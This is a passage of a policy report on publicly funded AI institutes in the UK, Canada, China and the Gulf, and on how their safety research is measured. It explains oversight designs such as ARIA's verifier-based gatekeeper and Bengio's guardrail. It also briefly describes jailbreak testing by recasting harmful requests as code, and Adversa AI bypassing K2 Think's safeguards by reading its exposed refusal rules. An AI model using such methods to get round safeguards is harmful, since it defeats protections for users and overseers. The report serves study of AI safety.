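INSAIT's best-known product is BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian language models. It built the first on a model from the French company Mistral and later ones on Google's Gemma, and used the same approach to make MamayLM, a Ukrainian model. Because it adapts other developers' models, INSAIT is a borderline case for this report, like the Gulf institutes that do the same. Still, it has produced a good open model for Bulgarian at a tiny fraction of the cost of a gigafactory. In 2025 EuroHPC chose Sofia as a site for one of its smaller AI data centres, in which INSAIT is a partner.

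## Funding and studying general AI without building it: the United Kingdom and Canada

The British and Canadian governments spend a lot on AI research, but neither has asked a public institute to train a frontier model. They have funded university research, mathematical methods for making powerful AI safe and, more recently, start-ups. Most of the bodies that receive or distribute this money fail at least one criterion for a state-funded institute pursuing general AI.

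| Body | Public money | Does its own research? | Aims at general AI or builds general models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, UK | £42 million at its founding and £100 million in 2024, among other grants | Yes | No |
| Safeguarded AI programme, UK | £59 million | No, it pays others | No, it works on using such AI safely |
| SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories, UK | Up to £60 million | Yes | Possibly, since SOFAIR plans new open models |
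| Sovereign AI Unit, UK | Up to £500 million, with £60 million more announced in October 2026 | No, it invests in companies | Only through those companies |
| Mila, Vector Institute and Amii, Canada | Part of C$125 million from 2017 and of C$443.8 million from 2021, plus provincial money | Yes | Some of their scientists do |
| LawZero, Canada | Private donors paid for its launch | Yes | It wants very capable AI that has no goals |

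### The Alan Turing Institute

The government and five universities founded the Alan Turing Institute in London in 2015 as a national centre for data science, and it took on AI two years later. Most of its scientists kept their university posts and gave it part of their time, so it worked on many subjects. Its researchers worked with NATS, the company that runs much of Britain's air traffic control, to build a simulated airspace for testing AI controllers. They also helped the University of Cambridge with Aardvark, a 2025 system that runs on a desktop computer and forecasts the weather from raw observations instead of simulating the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The institute lists among its policy results a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024.

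None of this was close to a large language model. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the data scientist Martin Goodson argued that the institute had been almost irrelevant to modern AI, and he blamed established academics' hold on its agenda. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that the Turing had not kept Britain at the forefront of the field.

The institute's leaders defend a narrower role. In 2025 they wrote that it should work where it has "unique value to add" (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*). George Williamson, who took over in 2026, accepts that it cannot match the big laboratories' budgets. He thinks it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing" (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

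That answer is fair for the frontier of 2026 but weaker for 2020. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened three years after the Turing, put a large team on one project and had WuDao 2.0 ready by 2021. An institute of part-time fellows with their own subjects would have found that hard even with the money.

The institute has since moved further from general AI. In October 2025, after resignations and government pressure to do more defence work, it launched a new programme for security, health and the environment, described in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025). Its goals include a national capability for environmental forecasting and AI tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks (Think Digital Partners, 2025).

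UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, then asked a panel to review the Alan Turing Institute. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence.

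Williamson, who used to run the unit that makes gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, has adopted that mission. He wants Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission. The United States gave him a recent example of why in June 2026, when it temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress". If the institute builds national models, it will become a borderline case like the Gulf institutes that adapt foreign models.

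### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started work in 2023 to fund research too risky for other public funders. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds research on how people could use general AI safely, on the assumption that somebody else will build it.

Developers usually test a model by checking its answers to many questions or by asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, explains that these methods can find problems but cannot rule them out, because users will try things the testers did not. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation within stated limits, as engineers expect for aircraft.

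His solution was a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only when it can show that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines its three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification in every case the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

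Suppose an AI runs the pump of a water tank that holds 100 units.

- **World model:** each hour, the new level equals the old level plus the water pumped in minus demand. Demand can be anything from 5 to 15 units. The model gives no probabilities, because its makers do not know how people will behave.
- **Safety specification:** the level must stay between 20 and 100.
- **Verifier:** a program checks each plan against every level of demand in that range.

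The tank holds 60 units. The AI proposes leaving the pump off for three hours because electricity will be cheaper later. If demand is 15 every hour, the level falls to 60 − 3 × 15 = 15, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns this case as the reason. The AI then proposes pumping 10 units an hour. The level can then rise or fall by at most 5 an hour, so after three hours it must be between 45 and 75, and the verifier accepts the plan. If the AI found no acceptable plan, a simple backup controller would take over.

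Nobody has to trust the AI here, however clever it is, but people do have to trust the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case where it may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand per hour, the three-hour plan has at least a 99.7% chance of being safe. For a month-long plan (720 hours), the guaranteed minimum drops to about 49%. The true risk may be much smaller than the roughly 51% this guarantee allows.

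A real system would be far too complicated for anyone to check by hand. The programme planned for AI to search for a proof and write it down as a certificate that a simple program could check. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so people need to trust only the checker, which might be a few hundred lines of code.

The idea suits power grids and delivery networks better than chatbots. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a formal definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using easier substitutes for vague concepts and treating human behaviour as a range of possibilities, like the demand for water. A wide range makes the guarantee more reliable but may leave the AI with hardly any plans that the verifier accepts.

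They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI could make those predictions inside a neural network that nobody can read. The gatekeeper needs a model that people can inspect, and the argument doesn't show that one exists for human affairs.

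### What ARIA changed

The original plan also had a diplomatic purpose. Dalrymple hoped to convince rival powers that they could safely use superhuman AI only inside such systems, that the research would take under 15 years, and that the restricted AI would still yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, each side could then rationally choose to cooperate.

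ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For machine learning, it planned to give £18 million to one organisation in Britain with strong security and a board required to put public benefit first. This was the closest the programme came to creating its own institute.

ARIA dropped the strand in November 2025, close to the deadline for applications. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He thought that probably none of the applicants would have won. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

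ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of applications in fields such as energy and logistics and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme changed focus because progress had disproved its assumption that companies might not release dangerous AI openly.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of May 2026, Ammann also concedes that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The new aim is to have fleets of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. One early candidate for such software was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In an American military programme, attackers failed to break formally verified software, even on a helicopter with people on board, which showed that the approach can work. But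 those proofs took experts a great deal of labour.

AI has greatly reduced the labour of verification, as the five-day computer check of the Ghys proof showed. ARIA's decision to fund tools therefore looks sound. It is also much less ambitious, because a verified firewall keeps attackers out of a water system but does not limit what a general AI does elsewhere. The programme ends in late 2027 and has not yet demonstrated a large verified system in everyday use.

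### New laboratories and a state investor

In June 2026 the UK government announced two public laboratories for fundamental AI research, which come closer to the definition of a state-funded institute. University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), and the University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD).

David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, thinks that current systems rely on too few basic designs and still make elementary mistakes. He wants to develop a new generation of open-source models, and the University of Edinburgh, a SOFAIR partner, says the technology should run on ordinary consumer computers. BOLD will work on new learning algorithms, AI that cooperates with people, and robots. The University of Oxford (2026) describes BOLD's goal as moving beyond ever-larger networks and datasets. Jakob Foerster, who heads BOLD,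 argues for this approach on the grounds that Britain cannot outspend the largest companies.

The budgets are small even for that plan. UKRI is giving each laboratory about £8 million at first, and the rest of the £60 million depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Each must spend £2 million on at least ten doctoral students. An equal split of the full amount would give each £30 million, slightly more than a single winner can receive from Germany's SPRIND competition. SOFAIR will pass the test if it builds general-purpose models. BOLD's case is weaker because its announced goals are new methods.

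The government is putting far more into companies. DSIT, the science and technology department, set up the Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025. By mid-2026 the unit had made three equity investments, the first in the AI infrastructure firm Callosum, and had given six companies time on public supercomputers, according to Rachel Reeves, then chancellor. The six include Cosine, Doubleword and Odyssey, and the government says some are using the machines to train advanced models. The government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* calls the unit a "sovereign venture fund". The unit does no research itself, so it falls outside the definition even if one of its companies builds general AI.

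The October 2026 package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave the unit half as much new money as it gave the UK AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models. It also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will therefore run largely on American AI, although the government wants to rely less on foreign technology.

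### Canada's three institutes

Canada adopted one of the first national AI strategies in 2017. The federal government funded it through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, which supported three institutes and created well-funded research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The aim was to keep scientists whom American companies were hiring away.

**Mila**, in Montreal, grew out of Yoshua Bengio's university laboratory and now has more than a thousand researchers and students. In 2014, members of that laboratory introduced the attention mechanism, originally for translation. Mila works on deep learning theory, health, climate, and AI safety.

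The Vector Institute opened in Toronto in 2017 with Geoffrey Hinton as chief scientific adviser. Ontario contributed C$50 million, and companies pledged more than C$80 million. Its researchers study machine learning and its use in hospitals and business. The province also wanted master's courses in AI to produce 1,000 graduates a year, a target better suited to employers' needs than to a search for general AI.

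The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton has the strongest link to the search for general AI. It specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2022 its best-known scientist, Richard Sutton, and two colleagues set out the "Alberta Plan", which has twelve steps, from simple learners that adapt continually to a complete prototype agent that predicts and controls what it experiences. Sutton expects an agent's goals to come from a reward signal and its knowledge from its own experience. Song-Chun Zhu of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also wants agents that learn by acting, but he would build in their structure and values at the start.

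The Alberta Plan is plainly about general AI, but it belongs to its authors, not to Amii as a whole. All three institutes also train people for industry, and none builds general-purpose models as its main work. Amii therefore comes closest to qualifying as an institute pursuing general AI, and Mila and Vector do not qualify.

### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about US$30 million from private donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its founding money does not qualify it as state-funded. It is best understood as a private project that grew out of public research, because Mila helped to set it up and Canadian public money had supported Bengio's research for decades.

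It also shares ideas with the British programme. Bengio advised Safeguarded AI and is one of the co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, and it could act as a guardrail for AI agents that do have them. In the approach of his that Dalrymple and colleagues outline, a neural network learns to estimate how probable each theory *T* is, given the data *D*. The probability that an action *a* causes harm is then an average over the theories:

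*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ_*T* *P*(harm | *a*, *T*) · *P*(*T* | *D*)

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies that an action carries a 1% risk, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 40% risk. The weighted average risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If the limit is 2%, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory alone is below the limit.

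Bengio's network could cover many more situations than a hand-checked model of a water tank, but its guarantee is weaker. The tank verifier covers every case in its model, while the network's estimates become reliable only with enough training. A theory that the network leaves out adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous the action would be if that theory were true.

### What the money bought

Britain has paid for useful applied research, an unfinished set of verification tools and shares in young companies, but its spending has not produced a public general-purpose model. The Alan Turing Institute's founding grant was comparable to the budget of the EU's OpenEuroLLM project, too small to expect a British GPT-4 from it. A more reasonable criticism is that the institute spread its money over so many subjects that it had no team ready when language models became important.

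Canada focused on funding researchers. CIFAR has appointed more than 100 chairs, and each of the three institutes has become the centre of a lively research community. The 2021 budget set aside C$60 million over five years to help the institutes turn research into products, an average of C$4 million a year for each. Most of the famous Canadian contributions, including Hinton's and Bengio's work on neural networks, came before the strategy, so it deserves credit for keeping a strong field in the country rather than creating one.

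Foreign companies have also gained from this spending. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, earned his doctorate under Sutton in Alberta. DeepMind opened a laboratory in Edmonton in 2017 and closed it in 2023.

Canada has since shifted its funding toward computing power and companies. Its 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI computing, and that December the government committed C$240 million to help Cohere, a language-model developer in Toronto, pay for computing power. That was almost twice the budget of the whole 2017 strategy. Cohere's founders came from the research community around the University of Toronto and Google's laboratory in the city, so Canada is now paying to keep a company that its earlier university funding helped make possible.

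## How much safety research the institutes do

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme funds only safety research, so its safety work is easy to measure. The institutes that build general-purpose models do safety research alongside other work, and none of them publishes the share of its budget or staff devoted to it. Outsiders therefore mostly count papers, and their totals depend heavily on which papers they include.

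### What counts as safety research

Safety research is technical work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), robustness (keeping a system reliable when someone tries to trick it) and tests for dangerous abilities. Scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 revised an international list of research priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), partly because autonomous agents had become more capable and more common.

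The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, defines safety as protecting people from accidents and misuse, and security as protecting the AI system from attack. Some work fits both definitions, such as stopping users from tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack.

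Chinese regulators also use *anquan* for content security, which means preventing AI systems from producing illegal or politically forbidden output. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites standards that the country's internet regulator released that March, in which some "safety" test questions concern core socialist values. Those questions are easy to leave out of a count of safety research. FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is harder to classify because it covers ordinary harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia lists it as safety research, which is fair for the questions about harm but doubtful for the rest.

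Ethics principles are distinct from safety research. BAAI helped to write the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which encourage research on the risks of general AI but are not research themselves. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Chinese measures now require research institutes to set up AI ethics committees. A committee may stop a bad experiment without anyone learning how an AI system behaves. The Swiss charter for Apertus is harder to classify because its eleven articles are principles, but the developers also trained the model on them, which is alignment research.

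Safety research can be hard to separate from ordinary product testing, which checks whether a system works well enough to sell or use. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, covered a government research academy's report that includes a "safety benchmark" scored by how often models invent answers. A bank would want to know this rate before buying a chatbot, but an invented drug dose can also kill someone. A reasonable rule is to count a test as safety research when it teaches people something about AI systems in general, such as why they invent answers, and to leave it out when it only ranks products.

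### Papers, staff, money and evaluations

Papers are the easiest output to count, but a count gives a minor variation on an old method the same weight as a discovery, and it misses unpublished work. It also depends on which sources are included. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Anthropic's safety share fell over time, but the paper suggests a harmless explanation, that the company's product teams had started to post more.

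Staff numbers would measure effort more directly, but safety staff are hard to count. Many scientists at these institutes also hold university posts, and someone who studies how networks store facts may not consider it safety work. There is no public count of safety staff at BAAI, BIGAI or any of the Gulf institutes.

Spending is the best measure of the institutes' priorities, but it is also the measure with the least available data. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figure for what independent Chinese safety researchers receive. The nearest statistic was the 14.6 billion yuan that Chinese charities received for scientific research of all kinds in 2023. In October 2023 a group of scientists called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund it in the same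 proportion. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI. Outsiders cannot check whether BAAI spends close to a third of its own research budget on safety.

There is no count of how often state institutes publish safety results for their models, but there is one for nine Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may have tested more in private. The count also gives one refusal score the same weight as a hundred-page risk report, and it makes a company that releases many small variants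 of one model look worse than a company that releases a single large one.

### The first surveys looked at projects

The earliest attempts to measure safety work among developers of general AI counted projects. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, identified 45 projects under way in 30 countries. He used their papers and websites to classify each as active on safety, moderately engaged, dismissive or silent. Most were not active on safety. The three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union's Human Brain Project, a publicly funded attempt to simulate the brain.

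McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The newer projects were smaller and more often in private companies. Most projects still showed no active work on safety.

This method records attitudes that a count of papers would miss, such as open dismissal of safety concerns. But a project could move into a better category by adding one paragraph to its website, and a two-person project counted as much as DeepMind. The 2017 survey also predates most of the institutes profiled here. It is now useful mainly as a baseline from a time when projects normally said nothing about safety.

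### 55,794 conference papers

In 2026 researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics.

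| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety research has grown, but the 2019 count of nine papers is suspiciously low. Researchers were already publishing many papers that year on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The classifier left out most of that work, presumably because it had little to do with advanced AI. Researchers now study similar weaknesses in chatbots and have good reason to put the word "safety" in their abstracts, so some of the growth comes from applying existing lines of research to new systems.

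Even among the 2,328 papers that the model accepted, the share depends on what counts as safety research. Interpretability accounts for 657 of them. Much of that work is basic science that would continue even if nobody worried about safety, and without it the overall share falls from 4.2% to 3.0%. The topics most relevant to AI that deceives people or escapes their control account for only 48 papers in eight years. These topics are scheming and deception, control (limiting the damage a hostile AI could do) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them).

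A second pass checked the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth has come from researchers without those links. Mila in Montreal ranked second among lead organisations with 46 papers, just behind the American training programme MATS. Mila's total is somewhat too high, because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or supervised, and the counting rule for companies was stricter. It is still good evidence that Canadian public money has supported a lot of safety research at an institute that does not build general-purpose models.

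### Counting by country and organisation

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety research much more broadly. It trained a classifier to find anything close to AI safety among hundreds of millions of academic articles. American organisations had authors on 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, which was 21% of the total, so the total must be about 56,000. The three conferences accepted roughly that many articles on all subjects combined.

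China came second with 6,772 articles, or 12% of the total, followed by Germany, Britain and India. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. It also came second among the most-cited articles, with 16% to America's 30%. India's output grew by 1,481%, but its articles averaged only 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, so much of this growth had little influence on other researchers.

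According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, this method uses a deliberately broad definition of safety research, its classifier makes mistakes, and its data leave out articles published only in Chinese. That omission matters most for China's state institutes. The same analysis, which ran to 2023, found that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, while the conference data for 2019 to 2023 give 0.9%. A difference is unsurprising because ETO's definition is much broader, and both figures are approximate.

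Tsinghua University, with 588 articles, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 494, are among the organisations with the most. The academy is a state body with more than a hundred institutes, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works on brain-like AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and BIGAI are not in the top ten. This is only weak evidence that they do little safety research, because all three are young, the tenth-placed organisation had 326 articles, and many of the three institutes' scientists also belong to universities in the same cities.

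### Concordia's count of Chinese papers

Concordia AI counts more narrowly than ETO. Its 2024 report included only papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors that were about frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models and dangerous specialised ones such as those for bioengineering. It found an average of 6 papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month in the six months to spring 2024. The 2026 edition, announced on 14 July in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes. Monthly counts fluctuate because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, but the upward trend is clear.

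Concordia identified the main research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, which in this field usually belong to the people who directed the work. In 2024 a group qualified if one such person had directed at least three papers, and eleven groups did. The 2026 report lists 28, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the whole Chinese field's papers, and no one has published this share for any other state institute. At April's pace, a tenth would be about six papers a month.

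Concordia is not fully independent, since it co-wrote a risk framework with the laboratory, but its method is public and anyone can check the result against the papers. The more important weakness is that the count covers only work on frontier models. Interpretability researchers often use small models because they are easier to analyze, so the count understates their work.

### One list, four answers

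The share of an institute's research that is about safety can vary widely depending on what is counted. Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), for example, is state-funded but does not have general AI as its mission. The *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) sorts the institute's research by subject. The issue for January to June 2026 has 64 pages of research summaries, 32 of them on AI. Three pages are under the heading "AI safety" (人工智能安全), one is under "computer security" and five are under "cryptography".

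| What counts as safety | Out of | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI research | 3 of 32 | 9% |
| AI safety | All research | 3 of 64 | 5% |
| AI safety and computer security | All research | 4 of 64 | 6% |
| AI safety, computer security and cryptography | All research | 9 of 64 | 14% |

The last row is too broad for most purposes, though someone who translated *anquan* as "security" throughout might arrive at it. The first row may also miss some safety work, because the thirteen pages on large models could easily include papers on alignment or interpretability. Each such page would add three percentage points to that row, so three of them would double the share to 19%. The share would fall if a strict reader excluded work under "AI safety" that concerns attacks on AI systems, as some of it may.

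Judging by page counts over half a year, between a twentieth and a fifth of this institute's research is on safety, depending on what one includes. Pages are a crude measure, and half a year is a short period. On its strictest reading, the call that Yao signed is for a third of spending to go to safety. The institute probably falls short of that, but page counts don't measure spending.

### Shanghai and the two Beijing institutes

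Among the institutes that clearly pursue general AI, only the Shanghai AI Laboratory combines a named safety team, a steady output of safety papers and a published policy on severe risks.

| Institute | Safety team | Examples of safety work | Published policy on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI | SALAD-Bench, tests that disguise requests as code | Yes, since 2025 |
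| BAAI | Research on large-model safety, led from Peking University | Expert meetings, early writing on the risks of general AI | None known |
| BIGAI | None known | Robots that infer people's priorities, the Tong Test | None known |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None known | None prominent | Promised in 2024, none known |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Several research groups | Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusals | None known |
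| Swiss AI Initiative | Part of the Apertus team | Training on a values charter, limits on reciting data | None known, though it has a charter of values |

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a report by the think tank IAPS, notes that safety is not the Shanghai laboratory's stated focus. The laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and produce technical advances. But it has built tools that safety researchers elsewhere can use. SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on misuse such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and writing malicious software. Another project turns harmful requests from ordinary language into code for a model to complete, then checks whether the model still refuses. This tests whether the model has learned to avoid the harm itself or only to recognise the usual wording of a harmful request. The laboratory's safety centre produced the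 risk policy and its tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

BAAI has been more of a meeting place for safety discussions. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, now its chairman, and Gao Wen, who leads Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote with colleagues about the dangers of general AI and possible ways to align it, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That was early for heads of large state laboratories anywhere. In March 2024 BAAI helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. BAAI researchers also took part in launching China's national AI safety network in February 2025, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay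 from China Focus.

All of this helps draw attention to safety, but little of it is technical research. The gap in physical safety research is more significant, because BAAI now builds world models and robot "brains". RoboBrain's check against false estimates of progress makes training more reliable, which could count as robustness work under a broad definition. There is no figure for how much other safety research BAAI does.

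The share of BIGAI's work that counts as safety research depends more on the definition than it does at the other institutes. Values are half of the Tong Test and one of the three parts of Song-Chun Zhu's theory, so Zhu could say that the whole institute works on alignment. BIGAI's clearest example of alignment research is a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics*, which Zhu wrote with colleagues at BIGAI and in Los Angeles. In its experiments, a group of simulated robots explored unknown ground for a human commander who cared about several goals to different degrees. The robots proposed actions, inferred from the commander's reactions which goals mattered more, and explained their choices so that the commander could correct them. The people and robots learned each other's priorities during the task.

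BIGAI's 2022 paper is real alignment research, though it assumes an honest machine and a person who wants it to understand them. Most of the institute's other work on values is meant to give an agent motives of its own, which people can want without being worried about harm. Stricter critics would say that giving a capable machine its own goals creates the problem that alignment researchers are trying to solve. Counting the entire programme as safety research would lead to the absurd conclusion that BIGAI is the safest institute in China, but counting none of it would leave out the 2022 paper. Until BIGAI publishes tests of what Tong Tong does when its values conflict with its instructions, the lower estimate is more sensible.

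### The Gulf institutes and the Seoul pledge

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi has made the most specific safety promise of any state institute. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the threshold at which severe risks would become intolerable and how the developer would keep its models below it. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below that threshold.

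There is no sign that TII met the deadline. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in 2025, and TII's was not among them. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that signed on the same day, had published one in time. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described global compliance as patchy and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

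It may well be true that the pledge was for frontier models and that a 7-billion-parameter Falcon wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. But TII knew the size of its models when it signed, and a framework for such small models would be short and easy to write. The broken promise is stronger evidence that TII had little to lose by breaking it than that its models are dangerous.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) signed nothing in Seoul but has done more safety research. In 2023 its scientists helped to create Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. They collected answers from six language models, had people label the harmful ones, and found that a small classifier could then do the labelling about as well as GPT-4. The classifier is cheap enough for a developer to run after every change to a model. The university has also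 worked on Arabic versions of such tests, which few companies have a reason to develop.

MBZUAI has been less careful with its own releases. When K2 Think came out in September 2025, the security firm Adversa AI got past its safeguards within hours. The model displayed its reasoning, including the rules that had led it to refuse, so attackers could see which rule to work around next. The university's openness also lets outsiders do safety research with K2 Horizon's published training data, but any resulting papers will count toward their own institutions' output.

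The Saudi and Qatari research institutes have not signed the Seoul commitments. Qatar's Fanar has a team that filters harmful content, which is mostly product work. No public data exist on safety spending or the number of safety staff at any institute in the Gulf.

### Are the papers worth anything?

Publishing safety papers may partly be a way for institutes to improve their reputation abroad at little expense. China's safety network calls itself the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks state support for it is probably meant partly to secure China a place in international discussions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the members and notes that the list does not include the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which was set up five months earlier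 to work on AI safety. Companies decide which AI systems most people use, and Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that leading Chinese companies treat safety more as compliance than as research.

The growth in safety papers has not clearly made models safer. Concordia, which monitors frontier models, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, even though the number of Chinese safety papers had grown by more than half in the year before.

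Researchers' motives don't affect whether their results are correct. SALAD-Bench finds the same weaknesses in a model whether the benchmark's developers wanted to improve safety, win promotion or be invited to London, and once an institute publishes a method, others can use it to expose weaknesses in the institute's own models. Concordia's risk indices are a poor test of the research because they measure models built by companies that may have ignored it, and because those models might have been worse without it.

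This defends the research quite well, but the number of papers is still a poor measure of how responsibly an institute behaves. Acts that require some sacrifice are better evidence, such as delaying a release, publishing a bad result about one's own model or keeping a promise with a deadline. TII failed to keep such a promise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has made the largest sacrifice of any of these institutes by writing down its own limits for severe risks and publishing tests against them.

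## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for severe AI risks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's written limits for severe risks are part of its safety programme, SafeWork. The programme rests on a principle about how fast safety should improve, which the laboratory's safety centre published in December 2024. In July 2025 the laboratory released a risk framework based on the principle, a report testing 18 models against the framework, and SafeWork-R1, a model meant to show that developers can follow the principle in practice. It updated the report in February 2026. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is an author of the 2024 paper and both versions of the report.

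### The AI-45° Law

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, picture AI development as a path on a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. They want both to improve at the same rate, so that the path rises at 45 degrees:

change in safety = change in capability

They think today's path is much flatter, because developers build a model first and then patch its weaknesses one at a time. They call the result "crippled AI". Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, not an observed pattern. It allows some deviation on either side of the line. According to *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the idea, a short dip below the line is tolerable, a lasting one makes a catastrophe more likely, and staying above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

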